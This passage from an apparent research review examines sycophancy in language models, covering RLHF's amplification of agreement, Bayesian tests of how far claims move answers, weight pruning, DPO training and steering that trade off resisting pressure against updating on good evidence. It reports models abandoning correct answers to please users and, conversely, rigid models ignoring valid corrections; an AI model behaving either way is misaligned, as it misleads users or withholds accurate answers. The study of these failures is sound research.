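| DeepSeek | On | 56.7% | 54.8% | 51.6% | 63.9% | 57.2% |
| Doubao | Off | 44.3% | 42.1% | 37.8% | 52.7% | 42.5% |
| Doubao | On | 62.8% | 63.0% | 58.5% | 73.1% | 69.5% |

When the user was wrong, the instruction raised accuracy only in Qwen. It lowered accuracy in all six settings when the user was right. In DeepSeek and Doubao, many correct answers became "Uncertain" even when the user was wrong. Without reasoning, Doubao's share of uncertain answers rose from 36.3% to 50.0%. Greater independence from the user may not explain all of these changes, because the same prompt also defined when to answer "Uncertain", including when the model lacked confidence. The other prompts had no such rule.

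### Acting before or after answer retrieval

If the two-step account of opinion registration and answer retrieval is right, an intervention should cost less accuracy when it removes the opinion signal before retrieval begins. A plain prompt contains little of this signal, so there is little to remove. Suppose that a direction w of length 1 carries the opinion. Researchers can remove it from a vector h with

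h_new = h − (h · w)w

where h · w is the amount of h that lies along w. If that amount is 5 in the opinion prompt and 0.2 in the plain prompt, the edit changes the first vector by 5 units and the second by only 0.2. Retrieval can then proceed from the question and the model's stored knowledge as usual. (A fixed push of −5 would change both vectors equally, which is a reason to remove a signal instead of steering against it.)

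After retrieval, the last position already contains a preference for (B). Weakening the direction for (B) also reduces accuracy on questions where (B) is correct, and a single vector used for all questions can't identify (D) as the right answer to this one.

The available results mostly agree with this prediction. In the Llama model studied by Chen, Ying and colleagues, ablating opinion heads restored many correct answers but slightly reduced plain accuracy. Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted an average pressure vector in the same model at layer 25, well after retrieval. This weakened the wrong answer much more than it restored the correct one. Attribution-guided steering acted at similarly late layers and often left agreement at the level that a constant answer would produce. The middle-layer heads in the TruthfulQA experiment lie between these cases, and steering them preserved first-answer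 accuracy. Pandey also found evidence that deference and accuracy can change separately, although that intervention made Gemma-2-2B more sycophantic.

These results come from different questions, kinds of pressure and interventions, so layer depth may not explain the difference. Setting a few heads to zero is also more selective than adding one large vector to the whole residual stream. A direct test would apply the same kind of removal to Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 to 16 and, separately, at layers 20 to 28. It would adjust both interventions until they reduced agreement with wrong opinions equally, then compare accuracy on plain prompts. The test would also need to include users who are right, because removing the opinion signal before retrieval removes good hints along with bad ones.

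## Sycophancy as too much weight on a user's claim

There are two explanations for why a model that would otherwise answer helium switches to hydrogen when a user suggests it. On the evidence account, the model treats the user's opinion as information about the answer, much as it would treat a line from a textbook, but gives it more weight than it deserves. If this is right, an edit that blocks bad hints should block good ones too. On the approval account, training on human ratings has taught the model to please the user, and agreeing is a way to do that.

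If sycophancy is approval-seeking, a claim should affect the model's answer most when it comes from the user and when the user will see the reply. If sycophancy is instead an error in weighing evidence, the same claim should also affect the answer when someone else makes it, and more so when that source seems reliable.

### Learning to agree from ratings

The approval account goes back to Sharma and colleagues. They found that people tended to prefer replies that matched their views, and sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Preference models, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use as a reward signal, sometimes made the same choice. Optimising replies against these models sometimes made the replies less truthful.

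Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training increases agreement with false claims. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its idealised form, it changes the probability of each reply y to a prompt x as follows:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β·r(x, y))

Here r is the learned reward, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Suppose a user says something false and the starting model agrees in 20% of its replies. Agreeing gets a reward of 1, and correcting the user gets 0. With β = 1, training raises the share of replies that agree to 0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8), or about 40%. With β = 2, it raises that share to 65%.

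If the starting model never agreed, the share would stay at zero, because this process only reweights replies the model can already produce. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia add that the effect practically disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge, but this holds only if the pressure is weak. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would agree 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 60% of the time with β = 5.

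Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing replies than among corrections. Under weak pressure (small β), this reduces to comparing average rewards, but under strong pressure (large β), a few replies with very high rewards can determine which average is higher. For example, if agreement always earns 1, while one correction in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0, agreement has the higher average reward and increases at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the corrections that earn 5 give corrections the higher average of e^(βr), so agreement decreases.

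The reward gap depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, so agreement can win most comparisons and still receive less reward on average. For example, nine in ten agreeing replies might each beat a correction 70% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 63% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.16. Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If they often share it, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, though this is still a conjecture.

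To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added wrong suggestions or "Are you sure?" challenges to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to correct it, then scored them with public reward models. Replies supporting the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Generating several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts, more so as the number of replies grew, and reduced it on the others. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

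The two instructions probably changed the tone of the replies as well as their content. Reward models may score an encouraging style higher, and the study did not control for length or sentiment, so the 30 to 40% figure may reflect more than a preference for agreement. The effect of preference training also depends on the data. In Tulu-3, the preference stage made the model abandon fewer correct answers.

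Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, λ would be 1, and agreement would return to 20%. They did not test the correction, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not remove any deference the model had before this stage of training.

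### How far a claim should move an answer

To call a weight excessive, one needs a standard for the right weight. Bayes' rule supplies one, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the claim if it is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the rival answer is true. Suppose a model puts the odds of helium against hydrogen at 8 to 1. A user then says hydrogen, and users like this one say so three times as often when hydrogen is correct as when helium is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and the odds for helium fall to 8/3, or about 2.7 to 1. The model should be less sure, but it should still answer helium, which now has a 73% probability of being correct.

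If the claim comes from a reliable reference work with a likelihood ratio of 40, the odds for helium become 8/40, or 1 to 5, and the model should switch. Any ratio above 8 is enough, so a model that mistakenly gives the user's remark a ratio of 20 will also switch, even though it combines the evidence correctly. On the evidence account, factual sycophancy is this mistake of giving a user's claim too much weight.

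The difference between two answers' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. In the earlier helium example, the user's remark turned (D)'s lead of 4 logits into a deficit of 2, a shift of 6. If those logits expressed beliefs, the model would be treating the remark as about 400 (e⁶) times more likely if hydrogen were correct than if (D) were.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge an update by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, since an unsupported claim may be true and good evidence may point to the wrong answer. They use Bayes' rule as an ideal and do not assume that models follow it. Outside invented examples, the prior odds and the likelihood ratio are usually unknown.

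### Testing models against their own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, a study published at the FAccT conference in 2026, get around this problem by asking the model for the numbers. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, the model states how likely X is, how likely E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. These three answers fix what the model should believe once it learns E:

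P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|¬X)(1 − P(X))]

If the model's estimates are 0.6 for X, 0.5 for E given X, and 0.25 for E given not-X, Bayes' rule gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for X given E. The researchers then ask the model directly for the probability of X given E and measure how far its answer is from 0.75. The prompt includes either no opinion, a statement that a named third party believes X, or the same statement with "I believe" in place of that person.

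The third-party version controls for whatever information someone's belief carries. The table shows the average shift in log-odds toward the stated belief when the model gave a single direct estimate.

| Model | Shift from a third party's belief | Further shift when the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
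| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The user's belief had an extra effect in every model. In Llama-3.2-1B it multiplied the odds by about 3.2, while in the two commercial models it multiplied them by less than 1.1. The small Llama models respond almost only to the user, which fits the approval account better. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift occurs when anyone holds the belief, even if it isn't the user.

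The results for Bayesian error are harder to interpret. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' direct estimates missed their own benchmark by 0.20 to 0.45 (root mean square error). Adding the user's belief changed this error by between −0.03 and +0.06. Atwell and colleagues stress that error rose when the model had already gone beyond the benchmark and the opinion pushed it further, and usually fell when the model had moved too little. But the rise in the first case is inevitable, because if the benchmark is 0.75 and the model says 0.80, any push upward increases the error.

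The benchmark P* also depends on the evidence E but not on the user's opinion, so even a justified response to an informative user would count as a departure. The tasks were forecasting how conversations end and judging moral and cultural acceptability, so the study provides little evidence about stored facts. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on its most consistent estimates cut the extra effect of the user from 1.163 to 0.120 but raised the effect of a third party from −0.042 to 0.657. Much of the model's deference had therefore spread to other people instead of disappearing.

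### Credible sources move models more than users do

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad make the fullest case for the evidence account in an October 2026 study. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They attributed this endorsement to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a reference work, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the model called.

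All of these sources influenced the models' answers. The user had more influence than a friend or stranger, but much less than the credible sources. A result from the lookup tool was especially persuasive, and for most models it was nearly as persuasive when the user merely said the tool had returned it. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

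The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, with stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. This is the right direction. On a question with ten options, a source whose errors are spread evenly has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / (0.8/9) = 2.25 at 20% accuracy, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. With prior odds of 8 to 1, the least accurate source shouldn't change the answer and the most accurate one should. (Real errors cluster on plausible options, which would lower these ratios for the options used here.)

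The researchers next looked at whether models that resist users also resist good corrections. The model had got half of the questions in this comparison wrong, and on those the user or the source endorsed the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

By the usual measure, Opus 5 is far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. But if the two kinds of question count equally, Opus 5's overall rate of 27% means that it accepted at most 54% of the credible source's corrections, while Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of them and at least 96% of the same source's false claims. Neither model separates good claims from bad ones well. Opus 5 may hold its answers more firmly, and with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of an answer, it would be right to ignore a source with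 a ratio of 81. But that confidence would be misplaced on the questions it had got wrong.

Differences in confidence can't explain changes within a single model. When system prompts or steering reduced deference to users, deference to credible sources fell too, with a correlation of 0.87 across the commercial models and 0.90 across two open-weight ones.

### Does it matter who sees the answer?

If a model agrees with users to flatter them, it would probably do so less when they won't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested for this by telling models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

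This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and checked that they understood. The researchers also added a second decision to the same prompt. The model could choose RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the reply, or SAFE, which earned a fixed number of points either way. To choose well, the model had to use the information about who would receive the reply.

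These checks show that a model can use the information, but not that it believes the information is true. A model might treat a message about private graders as part of a test or as a fictional scenario. Both conditions also told the model that only factual correctness counted toward its score. If approval influences a model's answers because approval is rewarded, this instruction removed that incentive from both conditions.

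Training may also have left a model with a tendency to agree that doesn't depend on trying to please the current user, and that can persist when no user is present. The test is therefore evidence against the explanation that the model adjusts its answers to win the user's approval, but it is much weaker evidence on whether rewards for approval produced the behaviour.

### Setting 1,000 weights to zero

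Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then tested whether the same parts of a model support both sycophancy and updating on reliable sources. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they looked for individual weights whose removal would make sycophantic replies less likely. They collected 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user, and estimated the effect of removing a weight w with

score(w) = average of −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

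where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic reply, which is high when the model finds that reply improbable. The derivative gives the change in loss for a small change in w, and multiplying it by −w extends this to setting the weight to zero. If w is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.5, the score is 0.1, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply a little less likely.

They computed a similar score on 512 ordinary examples, half general instructions and half factual questions with no opinion. For these, they averaged the size of the predicted change, since a large change in either direction would be unwelcome. Within each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights that mattered most for these examples. They ranked the rest by sycophancy score and set the top 1,000 in the whole model to zero, about one weight in ten million. Because the formula ignores interactions between weights,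 they used it only to choose the weights and then measured what the pruned model did.

The table shows how often the models gave in on new questions from the two datasets used for selection. The reflective prompt tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and the assertive prompt tells it not to change its answer just because the user pushes back.

| Model | Form of influence | Original | Pruned | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering |
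|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same wording as in selection | 57.4% | 37.5% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 55.0% |
| Llama | User wants a particular answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 4.3% | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| Llama | Challenge after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 46.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama | Challenge that claims to have reasons | 89.7% | 55.4% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Qwen | Same wording as in selection | 51.3% | 29.4% | 48.3% | 43.6% | 50.3% |
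| Qwen | User wants a particular answer | 73.6% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 35.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen | Challenge after the answer | 38.1% | 14.8% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen | Challenge that claims to have reasons | 72.1% | 45.5% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 66.4% |

Pruning reduced sycophancy in every condition, including those with kinds of influence not used to choose the weights. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices had almost no effect. Across all 12 conditions, however, the reflective prompt did better than pruning in 10 for Llama, and at least one of the two prompts did better than pruning in 2 for Qwen.

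The reflective prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 37.2% on TriviaQA, while the pruned model scored 57.7% and 61.6%. Pruning hurt Qwen more than Llama, lowering its score by 3.6 points on MMLU and 3.7 on one of two programming tests. The pruned models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so pruning had not made them generally insensitive to context.

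However, they had become less responsive to good corrections. The next table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it stated. Models received correct claims after answering wrongly and wrong claims after answering correctly.

| Model | Claim | User, original | User, pruned | Reliable source, original | Reliable source, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Correct | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
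| Llama | Wrong | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen | Correct | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Qwen | Wrong | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of a user's wrong claim by 35% and that of a reliable source's correct claim by 53%, so it weakened useful updating more. The result was better in Qwen, where pruning reduced the influence of the wrong claim by 42% and that of the correct claim by 25%.

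Judging by the original figures, these models also seem to give too much weight to nearly every source. For a source that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, with its errors spread evenly, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / (0.1/3) = 27, so its claim should move the log-odds by 3.3. Some sources in the experiment, such as several experts in agreement, justify a larger shift. But a bare wrong claim from the user moved Llama's log-odds by 5.59, a likelihood ratio of about 270, and a reliable source's wrong claim moved them only a little more. Qwen's shifts are too large to interpret as sensible beliefs.

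Finally, the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. When they reran the sycophancy selection with new examples, 84.7% of the weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen were the same. A selection based on trivia questions without claims shared 1% or less of its weights with the sycophancy set.

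The overlap is therefore real, but it is less than half of what a rerun recovers, so some weights may respond mainly to users. The trivia comparison rules out the possibility that the shared weights are for recalling facts in general. They could still be for picking whichever option the prompt names, because the trivia questions had no options. The ordinary examples also contained no corrections from reliable sources, so the procedure did not protect weights that help with both sycophancy and useful updating. The overlap shows that the two share some weights, but an intervention might still be able to separate them.

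### What remains of the approval account

The evidence account explains several findings that the approval account does not. Models' answers shift toward claims from strangers and tools as well as users, and the shift depends on how reliable the source is said to be. When a credible source contradicts the user, models favor the source, whereas a model optimized only for the user's approval would favor the user.

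One result in the pruning experiment counts against this explanation. Some test prompts only expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. A wish is not evidence of which option is correct, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. Yet Qwen gave in to wishes 73.6% of the time, more often than to the statements of belief and doubt used for selection (51.3%), and Llama gave in to both about equally often. This looks like accommodation, or perhaps obedience, since "Please let it be" followed by an option is almost an instruction. Pruning halved the effect of wishes in Qwen, so the weights it removed do more than process evidence.

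Training also seems to affect how much weight a model gives a user's claim. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, ranging from base to release, across five families. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version did so. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Under Bayes' rule, the same objection should overturn weak answers more often than strong ones, so this behaviour is hard to describe as ordinary updating with a single, excessive weight on the user's claim.

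The two accounts can both be partly right. A model may use a general mechanism for taking up claims from its prompt, as the shared weights and the attention heads already present in base models suggest, and rewards for agreement may determine how strongly that mechanism responds to users. The evidence from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad weakens the idea that the model tailors factual answers to win the current user's approval, but it leaves open whether approval during training determined how much weight the model gives a user's claims. Their pruning had no consistent effect on inflated feedback or excessive validation, and trying to please the user may play a larger part in those behaviors.

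Researchers could help settle this by attributing the same claim to a user, a stranger and a reliable source, and testing the model's response at every stage of training. If preference training increases the weight a model gives to all three equally, it makes models more credulous in general. If it mainly increases the weight given to the user, the approval account is right about why the excess occurs.

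## Reducing sycophancy without making the model rigid

A developer can make a model less sycophantic by making it respond less to everything in its prompt. The pruning experiment partly did this, because the pruned models also moved less toward correct claims from reliable sources. This kind of loss makes a model rigid, meaning that it keeps its answer even when the context contains good evidence or a credible source against it.

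### One score for two different models

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each answer 100 of 200 questions correctly. After every correct answer, a user proposes a wrong one without giving a reason, and each model switches to it in 10 of the 100 cases, a sycophancy rate of 10%. After every wrong answer, the user supplies a passage from a reference work that settles the question. Model A corrects 80 of its 100 mistakes, and model B corrects 10.

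At the end, model A has 170 correct answers and model B has 100, the same number it started with. Model B resists unsupported opinions only because it resists nearly any attempt to change its answers. A test that stopped after the first 100 questions would give the two models the same score. The Claude models tested by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad raise the same problem, because the one that yielded less to users also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources.

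### Pressure after a right answer, evidence after a wrong one

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both behaviours in four open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first turn, the model answers a question with no opinion in the prompt. If the answer is correct, the second turn applies pressure by naming a wrong one, as in "I think the answer is hydrogen. Are you sure?" If the answer is wrong, the second turn supplies evidence for the correct one. This comes either as a reference note or as the same text introduced by "I think". The two rates are

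R_UY = |S_UY| / |D_UY|

R_RU = |S_RU| / |D_RU|

R_UY measures unsupported yielding. D_UY is the set of questions the model first answers correctly, and S_UY is the subset where pressure makes its answer wrong. R_RU measures warranted updating, which the paper calls rational updating. D_RU is the set of questions the model first answers wrongly, and S_RU is the subset where evidence makes its answer correct. The invented model A has an R_UY of 10/100 and an R_RU of 80/100.

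The questions came from TruthfulQA, PopQA (facts about little-known people, places and works), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). The table gives each model's average over the four datasets before any intervention.

| Model | First answers correct | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating when the user states the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
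| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.6% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.0% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen yielded to pressure 56 percentage points less than Llama-3.2, but updated on a reference note only about 10 points less. A model can therefore resist pressure well without being nearly as rigid as the invented model B. All four models gave the same text less weight when the user presented it as a personal belief, which fits the evidence account of sycophancy better than the approval account.

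The updating rates depend on how much the model must infer from the evidence. In the paper's sample question from PopQA, the question is what Magdeburg is the capital of, and the note gives the answer, Saxony-Anhalt, so the model only has to copy it. In the TruthfulQA sample, the question is which country of at least one square mile is the smallest. The note gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco, and the model must work out that Monaco is too small. For every model, evidence corrected fewer than one in five wrong answers on TruthfulQA. The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted any note it was given would score perfectly on this half of the test.

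### Training to resist, to update, or both

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. One set of pairs rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, and a second rewarded correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Joint training used both sets. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1, in percentage points, on questions held out from training.

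| Dataset | Trained to | Change in yielding | Change in updating, reference note | Change in updating, user states note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resist | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Update | +20.7 | +7.8 | +7.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Do both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resist | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Update | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| PopQA | Do both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
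| EX-FEVER | Resist | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Update | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resist | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Update | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| AQuA | Do both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training Llama-3.1 to resist pressure reduced warranted updating more than it reduced yielding. The true-or-false format may exaggerate both changes. With only two possible answers, a model that reversed its answer after any second message would score 100% on both rates. Llama-3.1 started near that, at 91.2% for yielding and 79.9% for updating on a note, so its original updating score may overstate how well it used evidence. Even so, the trained model keeps many wrong answers after reading a passage that refutes them.

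The AQuA result suggests that the model may have learned to distrust the phrase "I think". Both the pressure and the user's version of the evidence begin with those words. Updating fell almost three times as much for the user's version as for the reference note. EX-FEVER shows no such difference.

There was no trade-off on PopQA, where all three forms of training improved all three measures. Training to resist pressure reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased both kinds of updating.

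When the four models were trained to resist, they yielded less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but at least one updating rate also fell in 9 of those 12. Ma and colleagues count all nine as trade-offs, however small the decline. In three of them, neither updating rate fell by more than 3 points, while in the other six at least one fell by more than 5. The four failures were all in Qwen, which had yielded least before the training and yielded more after it on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Fine-tuning on only the preferred replies also often produced trade-offs.

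Joint training improved all three measures in 9 of the 16 combinations, compared with 3 for training to resist. That is a better result than its description as a partial remedy suggests. But only one of the nine combinations involved Qwen, and joint training lowered both updating rates for Llama-3.2 on EX-FEVER.

An earlier experiment also supports training models both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers appeared in it and in the replies that followed, then trained models on pairs of better and worse replies. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion, this raised average accuracy across three models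 from 48.9% to 63.9%. Models trained only to resist or only to accept persuasion overcorrected.

The results for Llama-3.1-70B also show that a model can have a low sycophancy score even though training has made it less accurate. When the user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The accuracy of the version trained only to resist fell by 0.4 points, but only 43.9% of its first answers were correct, with large differences between training runs. The balanced version's accuracy was 73.2% before the user's reply and 73.4% after it.

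Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some resistance examples so that they were only as common as acceptance examples. Ma and colleagues merged their sets without balancing them, so the Llama-3.2 data had 233 pairs about pressure and 986 about evidence. This imbalance could explain some of the remaining trade-offs, although nobody has tested this on the same data. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also judged persuasion by whether it led to the right answer, not by how well the speaker supported the claim. After balanced training, a model switched answers mainly when it already gave the proposed answer a high probability and its own a low one. This protects stored knowledge but could also lead the model to reject good evidence for a surprising fact.

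### Why the two behaviours move together

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the attention heads and the hidden units of MLP blocks ("neurons") that contribute to each behaviour. They estimated the contribution of a component v as

score(v) = average of (v(f) − v(∅)) · ∂m/∂v

Here v(f) is the component's output after the feedback f, and v(∅) is its output without a second turn. The metric m is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. If the feedback raises a neuron's output by 2 and each unit of output lowers m by 0.3, the neuron scores −0.6.

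On TruthfulQA, the 50 highest-ranked neurons for yielding and the 50 for updating shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Two random sets of 50 would share far fewer than one on average. The two corresponding sets of 50 attention heads shared 26 to 35. In a separate check on PopQA, patching the top 5,000 components for a behaviour into a run with no second turn reproduced 63 to 85% of the shift that the feedback causes, while patching random components reproduced almost none.

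The components clearly matter, but the overlap may partly reflect how the model chooses answers in general. Both scores compare prompts with and without a second turn, and both measure the effect on the same kind of lead. A late neuron that promotes whichever answer the model is about to give would rank high on both lists, and in three of the four models, both shared and unshared neurons were most common in the final layer. The ranking also ignores the sign of the score, so a neuron could count as shared even if it favours the correct answer in one case and opposes it in the other. A neutral second turn, such as "Please answer again", would show how much overlap remains after removing the part due to answering in general.

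Ma and colleagues report that weaker entanglement leaves more room for selective improvement. The two Llama models fit this pattern, with 64 to 71% overlap among their top 5,000 neurons on EX-FEVER and AQuA, where resistance training reduced updating most, and 38 to 44% on the other datasets. But Gemma's updating fell most on PopQA, where its overlap was lowest.

The researchers also calculated a direction for each behaviour from the average change that pressure or evidence makes to the residual stream. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across the 16 combinations of model and dataset. These values need a baseline too, because adding any second turn changes the vector. Aamir and Bin Adil computed directions for four kinds of pushback in the same way, by comparison with prompts without pushback. They found cosines of 0.64 to 0.88 between these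 directions and attribute much of the similarity to prompt length and format. *Room to Reconsider* found a cosine of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the measure because shuffled labels gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9.

Whatever causes the alignment, it matters for steering. Let y be the yielding direction and u the updating direction, each with length 1, and let c be the cosine between them. Subtracting a units of y from the residual stream h gives

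h_new = h − ay

h_new · u = h · u − a(y · u) = h · u − ac

Pushing the vector a units against the yielding direction therefore also reduces its component along the updating direction by ac, where c is the cosine between the two directions. With a push of 5 units and a cosine of 0.6, the vector loses 5 units along the yielding direction and 3 along the updating direction. At the reported cosines, the unwanted change is 40 to 84% as large as the intended one. If updating depends on that component, steering against yielding also weakens updating.

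### Removing the shared part

Orthogonalisation subtracts from one direction whatever it shares with the other:

y_clean = y − (y · u)u

If y = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, so y_clean = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Subtracting 5 times this vector from h changes h by (−4, 3), which lowers the component along y by 4 and leaves the component along u unchanged.

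The clean direction is less efficient because a push of 5 moves the yielding component by only 4. The fraction of the effect that remains is √(1 − c²), which is 0.92 when the cosine c is 0.40 and 0.54 when it is 0.84. Orthogonalisation also protects updating only to the extent that updating depends on this one direction.

Ma and colleagues tested orthogonalisation on TruthfulQA with four models, three places to steer (the residual stream, attention heads and neurons) and three aims (less yielding, more updating, or both). They called a setting selective if yielding didn't rise and both updating rates increased. Orthogonalisation raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. Llama-3.2 gained the most, going from none to three, while Llama-3.1 fell from two to one. Gemma's best setting, which lowered yielding by 10.3 points and raised the two updating rates by 6.2 and 9.9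 points, used directions that still overlapped.

The gains are fragile because the test set has only 120 questions. For Llama-3.1, one question changes the yielding rate by about 1.9 points or the updating rate by about 1.5. In seven of the ten selective settings, at least one of the required gains in updating came from a single question. The selective setting in Qwen left yielding unchanged and corrected one more answer with each form of the evidence. The researchers also tried pushing in both directions and present their best configurations as an upper bound, so the results don't yet show that orthogonalisation works reliably.

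*Room to Reconsider* reports less favourable results. Steering Qwen3-4B at layer 18 lowered the share of right answers abandoned after pushback from 6.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. The trade-off was the same after removing the part that the steering direction shared with the corresponding direction for wrong answers. Steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the true labels replaced the classifier's predictions. Selective steering therefore needs a good estimate of whether the model is right, which may not be available for hard questions.

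These steering tests forced the model to answer without reasoning. Without steering, raising the reply limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens increased the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected after pushback from 12.3% to 43.2%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. The link between the two behaviours also weakened: a probe trained on whether the model corrected its wrong answers helped to predict which right answers it would abandon when replies were short, but not when they were long. The probe used the same vectors from before the reply in both cases, so the difference must come from the reasoning. The trade-off may therefore be less severe when a model has enough tokens to check its answer.

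### Steering toward a sceptic or a judge

*Playing Devil's Advocate* compares targeted steering with vectors for doubt and scrutiny. This comparison needs some qualification, and there is limited evidence that the vectors preserve accuracy when the user is right.

The study used ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. Each is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. Computing these vectors involved no examples of sycophancy, but the researchers used such examples to choose the steering strength. They tested Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3-32B on philosophical opinions.

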